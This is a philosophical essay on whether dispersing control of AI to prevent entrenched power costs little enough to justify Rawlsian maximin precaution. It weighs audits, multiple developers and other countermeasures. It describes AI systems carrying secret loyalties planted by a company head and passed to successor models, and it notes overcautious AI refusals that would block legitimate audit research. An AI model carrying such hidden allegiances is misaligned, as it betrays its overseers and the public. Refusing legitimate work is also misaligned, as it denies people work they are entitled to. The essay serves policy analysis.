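# What is given up by precaution against AI-enabled entrenchment, and whether the loss is small enough

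## The precautionary argument against concentrating AI, and its condition about costs

Concentrating AI means giving one project, company, state or small group control of the most capable AI systems. One worry is that this could lead to entrenchment, in which a ruler, regime or small group holds power in a way that others can no longer undo. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause this. According to the precautionary argument, societies should guard against it anyway, because the outcome would be intolerable and because they lose little of value by keeping control of advanced AI dispersed or checked. The reasoning comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who described when it makes sense to plan for the worst, and the environmental ethicist Stephen Gardiner, who turned Rawls's description into a principle of precaution.

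### Choosing without probabilities

A roulette player faces what economists call risk, because she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under deep uncertainty, a person knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. This is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes both from ignorance, where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

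In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, would give some probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone basing a decision on that number. Estimating how long an AI-assisted regime would last is much the same kind of problem.

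In such cases, the chooser can use maximin, the rule of taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls (1999) illustrates the rule in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, with three possible decisions. Each decision pays an amount, in hundreds of dollars, that depends on circumstances outside the chooser's control.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
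| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst results are a loss of $700, a loss of $800 and a gain of $500, so maximin selects decision 3. The calculation uses no probabilities. If the chooser had them, she could multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results, and she might well choose differently. Suppose circumstance 3 had a probability of 80 percent and the others 10 percent each. Decision 2 would then be worth $1,110 on average and decision 3 only $750.

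Rawls did not think maximin was a suitable guide to uncertain choices in general, and he gave a counterexample. Imagine a bold option that pays either nothing or n dollars, and a cautious option that pays either 1/n dollars or one dollar. The cautious option always has the better worst outcome, so a follower of maximin always chooses it. When n is a million, that means giving up a chance of a million dollars to guarantee at least a ten-thousandth of a cent. Rawls accepted that, as n grows, following the rule eventually becomes irrational.

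### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The rule needs special circumstances, then. Rawls listed three features of a situation that make maximin plausible, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

1. The chooser has no knowledge of the likelihoods, or only very insecure knowledge, and so has reason to discount any estimate of them.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, for what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
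3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that she can hardly accept.

Rawls thought these features worked best together, and that the model case for maximin had all of them to the highest degree. He applied maximin to the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They cannot calculate the odds of ending up at the bottom, where some principles might leave them without basic liberties and, in the extreme case, as slaves or serfs. Rawls's two principles protect equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only where these also benefit the worst off, so they secure what he called a satisfactory minimum. In Rawls's account, nobody in that position would gamble for more, chiefly because they would not risk their basic liberties for greater wealth. So the minimum that people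 are supposed to be content with consists of liberties as well as income.

Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to public policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Precautionary principles had a poor reputation at the time. Critics complained that anyone could invoke one to stop even a very beneficial activity because of a far-fetched fear. Gardiner answered them by restricting the principle to cases that meet Rawls's conditions.

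He began with a choice between two options, which Sunstein quotes. Under option A you will either receive $100 or be shot, and under option B you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot. B looks like the obvious choice when the odds are unknown, but Sunstein points out that A might be better if it were almost certain to bring the $100.

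The size of the prizes matters as much as the lack of known odds. A person who chooses B gives up, at most, the difference between $100 and a slap on the wrist, which is trivial compared with her life. If the prize were instead enough to pay for an operation that her child needs and could not otherwise have, maximin would still select B, because the worst outcomes would be the same, but B would no longer be the obvious choice.

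Gardiner also required that the threats under consideration be credible. Otherwise, anybody could defeat any proposal by inventing a disaster it might cause. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of precaution seem to agree on few points, but one is that the harm must be a realistic possibility. Sunstein notices a small puzzle here, which is that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves some judgement of its probability. Gardiner's position must be that people can sometimes tell that a danger is trivial even when they cannot put numbers on the dangers that remain.

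The resulting view, the core precautionary principle, is that maximin is reasonable when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are credible. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that this captures what precaution is, and argues that a handful of separate practices, drawn from navigational systems, match people's intuitions better than any single principle does. That objection concerns precaution across all its uses, so a person could accept it and still think maximin sensible in the narrow circumstances Gardiner described.

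Sources number the conditions differently, so it is safer to call the one about gains by a name, the care-little-for-gains condition. Rawls lists it second, and the Internet Encyclopedia keeps his order and adds credibility as a fourth condition. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, also lists it second but leaves it until last when he turns to the climate, where he suggests that people might care little about a cost of some 2 percent of world production next to a possible catastrophe. In a later survey, *Ethics and climate change*, Gardiner (2010) makes it the third point in his application and calls it the more contentious one. Sunstein lists it second but refers to it a few pages later as condition (3). Philosophers disagree about how demanding the condition is.

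### How advanced AI could entrench a small group

Rulers, even dictators, have always depended on soldiers who obey, officials who administer and workers who keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could end that dependence. They describe three ways a small group could use such systems.

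The most direct route is open loyalty to a leader, where an AI system carries out one person's instructions even when they conflict with the law or the public interest. One of Forethought's scenarios starts with rising tension between two powers. The military buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers are short of time, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. The robots will then obey some of his illegal orders. This can matter even if robots make up only part of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of the way.

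An AI system's loyalty can also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that follow his orders. He tells them to build a hidden allegiance to himself into the next generation of systems, which then does the same to its successors. Years later the army buys a descendant of these systems, tests it and finds nothing wrong. Outside auditors may miss the allegiance too, because they lack the necessary access or because their own AI is too weak.

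Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems is another risk, because it removes the check that many parties with equally strong systems could place on one another. Access may narrow because the cost of building the best systems keeps rising, a developer whose AI speeds up its own research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge rival projects. Inside the leading project, senior figures may be the only people with unrestricted use of its strongest systems. They could use these systems to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover by political means. Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange, because outsiders have no comparable systems for detecting them.

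*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought offers one explanation. Strikes and civil disobedience lose their force once machines do the work, and a ruler can replace even the allies who helped him into office. He can also set AI systems to pursue his aims far into the future. Pressure from abroad would remain, but it would weaken if his country led the world in AI by a wide margin. A single world government would face no such pressure, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the absence of competing states could help its constitution last for an extremely long time.

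All of this is reasoning about mechanisms, illustrated with invented scenarios rather than real cases. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but describes its scope as highly uncertain. It also lists developments that would work against concentration, such as a sharp rise in the number of leading AI companies, or competition that gives ordinary customers ever better models. The mechanisms are specific enough to make the threat credible in Gardiner's sense, but they do not yield a probability.

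### The argument, and the premise under test

Put Gardiner's principle together with Forethought's threat, and the precautionary argument looks like this:

1. AI-enabled entrenchment is a credible threat, and nobody has reliable probabilities for it.
2. Permanent concentrated power is an outcome that people can hardly accept.
3. If control of advanced AI stays dispersed and checked, the worst outcome is one that people can accept.
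4. People lose little of value by choosing dispersed and checked control.
5. Therefore they should choose it.

We can grant the first two premises for the sake of argument, but this is a real concession. Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually put some bounds on a probability, such as between 1 and 5 percent. With bounds that tight, the case for ignoring likelihoods altogether would be much weaker.

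Premise 3 requires checks that work so well that entrenchment stops being a realistic prospect. If entrenchment remains a credible outcome of dispersed control, both options share the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Forethought warns of a serious risk of coups even where several companies have similarly capable systems, but believes that countermeasures begun in time could reduce the risk to very low levels. Dispersal may also have dangers of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* denies that either pattern, concentrated or diffuse, is automatically safe. A precaution that made some other catastrophe likely would not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

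The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, which is the one under test. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) say that precautionary principles appeal because they offer a shortcut. Nobody has to work out whose risks count for how much, unless avoiding the catastrophe requires a large sacrifice or is itself dangerous. They accuse climate ethicists of assuming that the remedies are available and affordable, and a defender of dispersed AI could make the same mistake. Forethought, by contrast, advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Whether the premise holds will depend largely on the precaution, since an audit for hidden loyalties and a ban on a national project involve quite different sacrifices.

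Critics of the fourth premise can point to four kinds of loss. A government that holds back from automating its own offices may collect revenue, enforce the law and deliver services less well. A state that declines to pool its computing power and talent in one secure project may fall behind a rival that does. Wide access to powerful systems may help terrorists, and limits on surveillance may make them harder to catch before they release, for example, an engineered virus. Rules that slow the building or use of the best systems may delay economic growth and the improvements in health and living standards that would come with it.

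## What it means to care little for the gains forgone

A chooser meets the care-little-for-gains condition if she cares very little about doing better than the worst result of the cautious option. In Rawls's table, maximin selects decision 3, which pays at least $500, while decision 2 might pay $1,400, so she would care very little about the $900 difference. She may actually give up less than that, because decision 3 can also pay more than its minimum. In the circumstance where decision 2 pays $1,400, decision 3 pays $800, so caution costs her $600. That $600 is a forgone gain, meaning a benefit above the guaranteed minimum that she loses, or has to wait for, because of a precaution.

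The sum of money does not settle whether she cares, though. In the wording that Sunstein quotes, Rawls ties the condition to the chooser's "conception of the good", roughly her view of what is worth having in life. Someone else might care a great deal about the same $600. Anyone who applies the condition to public policy therefore needs a standard for calling a loss little, and there are at least four candidates:

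1. On the absolute reading, the gains are small in themselves.
2. On the relative reading, the gains may be large, but they are small next to the catastrophe.
3. On the sufficiency reading, the gains add little of value to the lives of people who already have a satisfactory minimum.
4. On the incommensurability reading, no gain of any size can outweigh the catastrophe, because the two do not belong on one scale.

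### One gain against the loss of political freedom

A hypothetical case shows how much these readings differ. A prosperous democracy could pool its AI in one national project. The project would double average income within twenty years if it went well, but if it went badly, the people running it would take power permanently. Keeping AI dispersed would raise average income by half over the same period and preserve free elections whatever happened. By choosing dispersal, people would give up a chance of being a third richer than dispersal would make them, and they would avoid a risk of losing their political freedom for good.

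On the absolute reading, the condition fails because a third more income is a lot of money. Few real policies would meet such a strict standard. Sunstein notes that Elster, who defended maximin for decisions about nuclear power, had in mind cases where the alternatives have the same best outcome, so choosing cautiously does not lower the best possible result.

The relative reading gives the opposite result if people think permanent dictatorship is far worse than a smaller rise in income, as most probably would. But this reading is too easy to satisfy. The worse the catastrophe, the larger the sacrifice that counts as little, and almost any sacrifice looks small next to a loss that continues for every future generation. Comparing sizes also ignores likelihood, since a gain one-hundredth the size of a catastrophe is still worth pursuing if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. The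 relative reading therefore depends heavily on the premise that nobody knows the odds.

Under the sufficiency reading, whether the condition holds depends on how well off people are to begin with. Citizens who are already comfortable, and who will become 50 percent richer under dispersal, may find that the extra third would change their lives very little. In a poor country, the same third could pay for clean water and basic medicine, so the condition would fail there even though the percentages and the catastrophe are the same.

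On the incommensurability reading, some outcomes are so bad that potential gains cannot outweigh them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this interpretation of the condition to the economist Jonathan Aldred. The case easily meets the condition on this reading, and would do so even if the national project multiplied incomes by ten. The reading is most persuasive when the gain is money. Suppose instead that the project would find a vaccine that saves a million children, and that dispersed developers would miss it. A person who would never sell her vote might hesitate to give up that vaccine.

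Aldred (2013), in *Justifying precautionary policies*, also makes incommensurability a matter of degree. He argues that precaution can rest on a combination of uncertainty and incommensurability, and that the more there is of one, the less is needed of the other. If experts could establish that the chance of entrenchment lay between 1 and 5 percent, a defender of precaution would need a stronger claim about the incommensurability of freedom than she needs when the chance is unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later came to think that the absence of probabilities played only a minor part in his argument, and that the acceptable minimum and the intolerable alternatives were crucial. If he was right, some knowledge of the odds would not by itself make it sensible to gamble.

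### Gardiner's climate case

Gardiner himself applied the condition to climate change. In the passage from his 2006 paper that Sunstein reproduces, he concedes that the costs of stabilising emissions are large in absolute terms, but holds that they still satisfy the condition because the global economic system can reportedly manage them and because they look modest beside the potential costs of climate change.

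This is mainly the relative reading, with an element of sufficiency. Gardiner compares the size of climate damage with the cost of cutting emissions. He treats both as measurable on the same scale, so he isn't claiming here that climate damage is too bad for any saving to outweigh. Calling the costs manageable adds that people could pay them and still live acceptably.

Sunstein does not believe that governments can or should care so little about these costs. If nations followed maximin on climate change, he says, they would immediately spend enormous sums, and much higher energy prices would probably bring unemployment and poverty. Steigleder and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet call the costs manageable, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working global carbon-free energy system would look like, or how to build one in time.

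They also point to a difference between Rawls's thought experiment and real policy that matters well beyond the climate. Rawls could treat the people in the original position as a single chooser, who bears both the losses from caution and the danger of going without it. In climate policy, people alive today pay and later generations benefit. Many people alive today are in severe hardship, and some may be unable to bear a cost that the world economy as a whole can manage.

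Judgements about which losses are small enough to accept also go out of date. In 1983 Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as merely interesting side options in energy supply. Sunstein quotes the remark to show how badly some of the old arguments about nuclear power have aged. A government that calls the loss from a precaution small or ruinous is making a forecast, and this is at least as true for AI.

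### Do people with enough still want more?

Critics of Rawls objected early on that sensible people still want more once they have a decent minimum. In 1974 the economist Richard Musgrave wrote, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that people may well wish to accept a lower guaranteed floor in exchange for larger gains. A year earlier, the political philosopher Brian Barry had argued that people in the original position would choose a modified form of maximising average welfare over maximin, Rawls's rule for the worst off. "Barry, Brian", an entry in a Rawls reference work (Mandle and Reidy 2014), calls that argument plausible but holds that Barry misunderstood how Rawls derived maximin.

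*Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin 1980) gives the fullest version of the objection by working out what Rawls would have to assume. Rawls's table lists payoffs in money. Hubin rewrites it to show how much each payoff would have to matter to the chooser if she cared little for anything above 5.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
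| Decision 3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Payoffs below the minimum keep their full weight, while anything above it counts for only a fraction of its value. Decision 3 can now leave the chooser worse off by at most 0.6 and better off by 12 or 13. Hubin agrees that anyone should take such an option, as long as the circumstance in which it leaves her better off is not too improbable to consider.

Hubin doubts that anybody values things this way. He argues that each increase above the minimum would have to be worth at least as much as all later increases put together. If the first extra $1,000 a year improved your life by one unit, all further thousands together could add no more than one unit. Hubin observes that most Americans already have more than any reasonable minimum, yet they do not regard a $5,000 raise as barely better than a $500 one. Rawls could set the minimum so high that people lose interest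 in more, but some people's life plans include winning the America's Cup, and no society can guarantee everyone enough for that.

*Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a book chapter on Econlib, makes a similar point with climbing boots. A climber whose only aim is to reach one summit needs one pair and has no use for a second. If people wanted income that way, they would take any option that guaranteed them enough and would have no reason to think about uncertainty. But people are never indifferent to having more. Their need for goods is intense below the minimum and weaker above it, so there is still plenty of room for ordinary trade-offs.

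Rawls has a good reply to this, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. He never assumed indifference. The people in his original position prefer more primary goods to fewer. These goods are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect, which are useful whatever one wants from life. People in the original position care little for additional wealth only compared with what they would have to risk to get it. Rawls gives the example of freedom of conscience. He thinks that a person who would gamble the right to practise her religion for a chance of some extra benefit does not understand what a religious conviction is.

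The Encyclopedia also revisits Rawls's counterexample to maximin, in which a cautious chooser passes up a possible fortune to guarantee herself a fraction of a cent. Her choice makes sense if she needs exactly that fraction to save her life, but otherwise looks absurd. Even someone who enjoys gambling has reason to be careful when the choice determines what society he will live in, since he might end up in a repressive one that never lets him gamble again.

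Hubin's requirement is stricter than it needs to be. The gains actually on offer need only add up to little compared with the fall below the minimum. A worker can want the $5,000 raise very much and still refuse to risk her political rights for it. With this weaker requirement, however, the sufficiency reading becomes largely the same as the relative one, and differs only in its attention to the minimum.

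That minimum is where the reply can fail. Chiong, in *The Social Safety Net*, points out that the best minimum anyone can guarantee may still be too low. He uses a table much like Rawls's:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects decision 3, with its guaranteed 5. But suppose people need at least 6.5 for a tolerable life. Decision 3 gives them that only in circumstance 3, while decision 2 gives it to them in circumstances 2 and 3. The gains above 5 then matter enormously, and decision 2 is the better choice even though its worst result is lower. Sunstein's remarks about genetically modified food describe such a case. Strict regulation might prevent the worst outcome but also remove a cheap source of nutrition for people in extreme deprivation.

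So Rawls's reply defends the precautionary argument against only one sort of loss. If dispersed control of AI leaves comfortable people less rich than they might have been, they can reasonably accept that to keep their liberties. But the reply fails if dispersed control leaves them unable to feed themselves or exposes them to conquest, because they would then lose part of the minimum it assumes they have.

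A further complication for maximin is that people who want to secure a floor could choose, among the options that guarantee it, whichever brings the most benefit beyond it. Hubin credits this suggestion to R. M. Hare. Experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Sunstein cites, found that most people favour a similar rule when choosing how to distribute goods. They maximise the average but let nobody fall below a decent minimum. A defender of precaution against entrenchment can adopt this approach without much difficulty. It would commit her to finding the precautions that sacrifice the least while keeping power removable, instead of those that make the worst case as good as possible.

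### Sunstein's dilemma

Sunstein says that a society should of course pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. This is obvious without Rawls or Gardiner, so maximin is trivial in such cases. He adds that real disputes about regulation are nearly always about precautions that are expensive or create dangers of their own. The condition that we care little for the gains forgone then fails, and maximin can apply only if we decide that the condition was too strict and drop it, in which case the principle needs a new defence.

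He uses two numerical examples to show what dropping the condition would involve. In one, an option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while its rival has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first option, which gives up 5 in the best case to save 1 in the worst. That choice is hard to defend if the step from −5 to −6 is a minor nuisance, but it looks much better if the step is the difference between living and dying.

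The other example is a ban on a new technology. Compared with a ban, allowing the technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, and the probabilities are unknown. Maximin requires the ban, which gives up a possible gain 200 times as large as the loss it prevents. Sunstein thinks a regulator who can easily absorb a $10 million loss might reasonably choose the option with the best possible outcome instead.

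These examples count against maximin as a general rule but do little to weaken Gardiner's principle. A country could accept a loss of $10 million, so the case also fails Rawls's condition that the worst outcome be one we can hardly accept. Sunstein presents the examples as a way of building on Rawls and Gardiner. He argues that a regulator can often roughly compare costs and benefits without probabilities, by asking how bad the worst case is and what she would lose by avoiding it. She needs to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse.

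Many losses are larger than a dollar but not ruinous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gardiner used insurance as an everyday example of his principle. A household that pays $1,500 a year to insure its house would rather keep the money. The premium is not trivial, but paying it is not foolish if the household can afford it. Sunstein takes a similar position. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not bring extremely significant losses. That condition on losses is considerably weaker than Rawls's "very little, if anything". It avoids the objection that the principle is trivial, but it requires somebody to estimate the losses, and precautionary principles were attractive because they let people skip that step.

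Bearable losses can also accumulate. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities, some as high as 90 percent. Removing any one of these hazards would be expensive but not disastrous. If the society follows maximin, it spends first on removing the possible catastrophes, and may have nothing left for serious harms that are very likely to happen. Entrenchment is one of several uncertain catastrophes that governments must consider, so the losses from guarding against it should be added to the losses from guarding against pandemics and wars.

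Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He does not estimate those gains or say which precautions he has in mind. Removing every worst case might well require people to stop developing advanced AI. A precaution against entrenchment is narrower because it restricts who controls AI but still lets people build and use it. The gain forgone is the difference between AI's benefits under concentrated control and its benefits under dispersed control. If those benefits were 100 under a single project and 90 under several, the gain forgone would be 10.

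The loss stays that small only if several developers can deliver most of what one could, which depends on the precaution and the kind of benefit. Still, Sunstein's conclusion supports precaution more than his remark suggests. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has unknown probability and it would be unwise to wait and learn more, and he includes AI among his examples. But he also wants regulators to remember that the best cases may promise "miracles".

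### If freedom has no price

The incommensurability reading makes the size of the forgone gain irrelevant. That might seem to avoid the dilemma, but a result the philosopher Martin Peterson published in 2006 shows that accepting this reading means giving up a rule that allows trade-offs between danger and benefit. Suppose two policies have the same possible outcomes, including permanent dictatorship, and neither policy's chance of dictatorship is negligible. The bolder policy is considerably more likely to end in dictatorship, but also much more likely to cure several major diseases. Under a precautionary rule, we should reject the bolder policy. Under a rule that allows trade-offs, a big enough improvement in the good prospects can make up for some additional danger. Peterson proved that precise versions of the two rules contradict each other.

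The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had assumed people can weigh fatal outcomes against others, which believers in incommensurability deny. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops this assumption and allows that people may be unable to compare the value of some outcomes and the likelihood of some events. The contradiction still arises if they find even one option like the bolder policy acceptable.

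Anyone who holds that no gain can outweigh the loss of political freedom must refuse every such option. Few people live like this. The Econlib chapter notes that we accept some risk of death in everyday life, and societies take chances with their freedom too. Most democracies keep an army, even though an army strong enough to defend a democracy is usually strong enough to overthrow it. A defender of the view could answer that countries recover from ordinary coups and that only a permanent loss is too great for any gain to outweigh. That answer is consistent, but the case for refusing then depends heavily on whether the loss would be permanent.

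She might also object that the proof relies on comparing likelihoods, whereas Gardiner designed his principle for situations without reliable probabilities. Stewart responds that a sound precautionary principle should still give the right answer when such comparisons are available. One is available for AI, because the argument for dispersal rests on the premise that concentrated control is more likely to end in entrenchment, even if nobody can say by how much. So the result applies here, although it does not count against maximin where people cannot even say which option is more dangerous.

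Another of Stewart's proofs concerns rules that treat all catastrophes alike. Suppose two policies are equally likely to end in entrenchment, but the entrenchment would probably be confined to one country under the first and probably cover the world under the second. Under a rule based only on the chance of some catastrophe, both policies are acceptable. It is common sense to prefer the first, and the two judgements are inconsistent. Stewart grants that a supporter of precaution could give up this part of the rule. The supporter would then have to compare catastrophes with one another, moving away from treating them all as too bad to measure.

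Stewart suggests combining precaution and trade-offs by applying them in turn. A decision-maker first keeps only the options that are best on average under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then chooses from these the one whose lowest average across all reasonable estimates is highest.

Suppose that reasonable estimates of the chance of entrenchment under a single AI project run from 0.1 to 10 percent, and that success is worth 1, entrenchment −100 and dispersed control 0. The project's expected value is then about 0.9 on the most optimistic estimate and about −9 on the most pessimistic. Each option is best under some estimate, so the first step of Stewart's rule keeps both, and the second selects dispersed control. If success is worth 20 instead, the project's expected value is 8 even on the most pessimistic estimate, and the first step eliminates dispersed control.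 A large enough gain therefore rules out the precaution under Stewart's rule. Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer the opposite order, in which people first avoid catastrophe and then look for the highest average. Under that order, the larger gain would not change the choice.

Perhaps no formula will settle the matter. *There is no core to precaution* rejects any single precautionary principle and assigns separate precautionary practices to different stages of dealing with a problem. If that is right, a government that finds the forgone gains too large to justify using maximin may still have reason to be careful in other ways, such as by delaying a national AI project or making sure it can later break the project up.

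### A working test

We can judge whether a loss matters little by asking how large it is, whether it is permanent, and whether the minimum that remains is acceptable.

Whether a loss is small depends on how it compares, first with what concentrated control of AI would have delivered, and then with the harm of entrenchment. It also depends on what the same people are already giving up for other precautions.

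It matters whether a forgone gain is lost permanently or only delayed, because a society that keeps AI dispersed can often reverse that choice later, which an entrenched society cannot do. If a medical treatment arrives five years late, the people who die in the meantime lose everything, but later generations still receive it. A permanent loss is much closer in kind than a delay to the catastrophe the precaution is meant to prevent.

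The minimum is acceptable if people keep their basic liberties, their physical security and enough to live on even when the cautious option turns out badly. This must be true for the worst-off people, even if the average person is well above the minimum. A precaution that pushes people below that level fails the condition even if the total loss is small. If everyone stays above it, a large but temporary loss will usually pass on the relative reading. The hardest cases are large, permanent losses among people who would still have enough. These losses fail on the absolute reading and pass on the incommensurability reading. On the other two readings, whether they pass depends on how much the lost benefits would have added to people's lives.

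## Which losses count as costs of precaution

The cost of a precaution is whatever people would have had without it but don't have with it. Suppose government auditors spend six weeks checking a company's new AI system for hidden loyalties before its release. If the company would otherwise have released the system immediately, its customers lose six weeks of the extra benefit it would have given them over the old one. If the company was going to spend eight weeks on safety tests anyway, and the auditors can work alongside the testers, the audit causes no delay and costs only fees and staff time.

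A list of diseases that AI might cure shows that precaution sacrifices a lot only if the cures depend on having one developer instead of three, or on keeping legislators away from the best systems. But precaution can also sacrifice real benefits. If a government is about to merge its country's developers, a ban on the merger loses everything the merged project would have achieved beyond what the separate companies manage. The same ban loses nothing in a country where nobody is planning a merger, but it also achieves little there.

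### The main precautions and what each gives up

Forethought recommends most of the measures below. The costs are rough judgements, and several depend on how strictly a government applies the measure.

| Precaution | What people give up | Likely cost | Also helps against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers instead of one | Pooled talent and computing power, tighter security | Possibly high | Dependence on a sole supplier |
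| Sharing access with legislatures, auditors and other trusted bodies | Some secrecy | Low for most abilities, higher for weapons and hacking | Security flaws that defenders can fix first |
| Rules against using AI to seize power | Legitimate work that resembles misuse | Low if narrow, high if overcautious | Ordinary crime |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Fees, staff time, some delay | Low at today's standard | AI with unintended goals, foreign sabotage |
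| Buying critical systems from several suppliers | Economies of scale, easy compatibility | Moderate | Flaws common to every system |
| Limits on police and military uses | Speed of command, some uses at home | Varies widely | Accidents, unlawful orders |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Some trade secrets | Low | Concealed safety failures |

Keeping several developers could be the largest sacrifice. Forethought concedes that a single project might invest more in safety, face less pressure to race and protect its models better against foreign theft. How much a country gives up depends on how many developers are enough. In AXRP's 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that two separate companies would already provide much of the protection. Each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties. An army could install both, so that one company's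 system controls a robot and the other's can shut it down. This only works while the two are roughly equal, because a company far behind the leader cannot audit it. But supporting a second strong developer is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up large projects. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which one project trains the systems and several organisations sell access to them.

AI abilities can be shared with some people without being released to everyone. Forethought would make AI's skill in planning and strategy widely available, but would give its hacking skills first to the people who protect critical systems. Employees and auditors should be able to use the systems that do AI research, since they need them to detect sophisticated hidden loyalties. Several government bodies should oversee AI's ability to design weapons, but it should not be released more widely. Every additional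 user might leak or misuse something, so the risk rises with the number of users and the danger of the ability. Giving a legislative committee monitored access to a planning system adds very little danger.

Rules against helping anyone seize power would go into government contracts and into model specs, the documents that describe how developers want their AI systems to behave. But legitimate work can look like misuse. *AuditBench* (2026), a test for auditing methods, consists of 56 AI models in which researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI system that refused all help with planting loyalties would have refused to help build this test. Forethought proposes letting such work go ahead but logging it for later review, or requiring several people to approve it. Researchers would then have some extra paperwork but could still do the research.

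Audits that place little burden on a company give limited protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to examine a model's internals, its training and the company's use of computing power, and to interview staff. The company could protect its secrets by letting only a few auditors read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

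The proposal has four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Audits at the lower levels can't rule out that a company head has planted a secret loyalty, because he would be deceiving the auditors. Nobody can yet say what an audit that could catch him would cost.

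Forethought wants armies to buy robots from several manufacturers that use AI from different developers, because a hidden loyalty could spread to all the robots if their AI came from the same developer. The army pays for some duplicated work and for making the systems compatible.

A country gives up more under some limits on force than under others. One of Forethought's more speculative ideas is a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. The country would lose nothing abroad, and would rely on human soldiers to deal with any uprising at home, as it always has. Another idea is to require several officers to approve orders to large groups of weapons, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Getting approval takes time, which could matter a great deal during an attack. Limits on police surveillance can also make terrorists harder to catch.

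Transparency causes the least loss when companies adjust what they disclose to the audience. Under Forethought's scheme, selected officials, expert bodies and legislators from all major parties would learn what the strongest systems can do and who is using them, while the public would see an edited version. Protecting whistleblowers causes very little loss unless there is something to report.

### Cheap measures, and measures that people want anyway

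Audits, whistleblower protection, disclosure to trusted bodies and narrowly written rules involve small losses. Keeping developers separate can involve large ones, as can strict limits on military use. Using several suppliers falls somewhere in between. A badly designed rule can turn a small loss into a large one. Forethought warns that overcautious rules would be harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Such a leader could call them a waste of money and be partly right. Keeping the losses from a precaution small therefore helps to keep it in force.

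Several of the measures that give up little also protect against misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. An auditor looking for hidden aims doesn't need to know whether a person planted them or they arose by accident in training. The behaviours in *AuditBench* include secret loyalties, excessive deference to users and opposition to AI regulation, and the same investigative tools apply to all of them. Davidson told AXRP that most measures against coups also help against misaligned AI, and that the only real conflict between the two aims is over whether to merge developers into one project.

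This overlap reduces the cost of precaution against entrenchment. If a government would spend $9 million anyway on auditing a model for unintended behaviour, and a search for planted loyalties raises the bill to $10 million, the precaution costs $1 million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke recommended "dual purpose" policies for a similar reason. Some measures against climate change, for example, also improve the local environment, so they bring a benefit even if they fail in their main purpose.

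### How long a loss lasts, and who bears it

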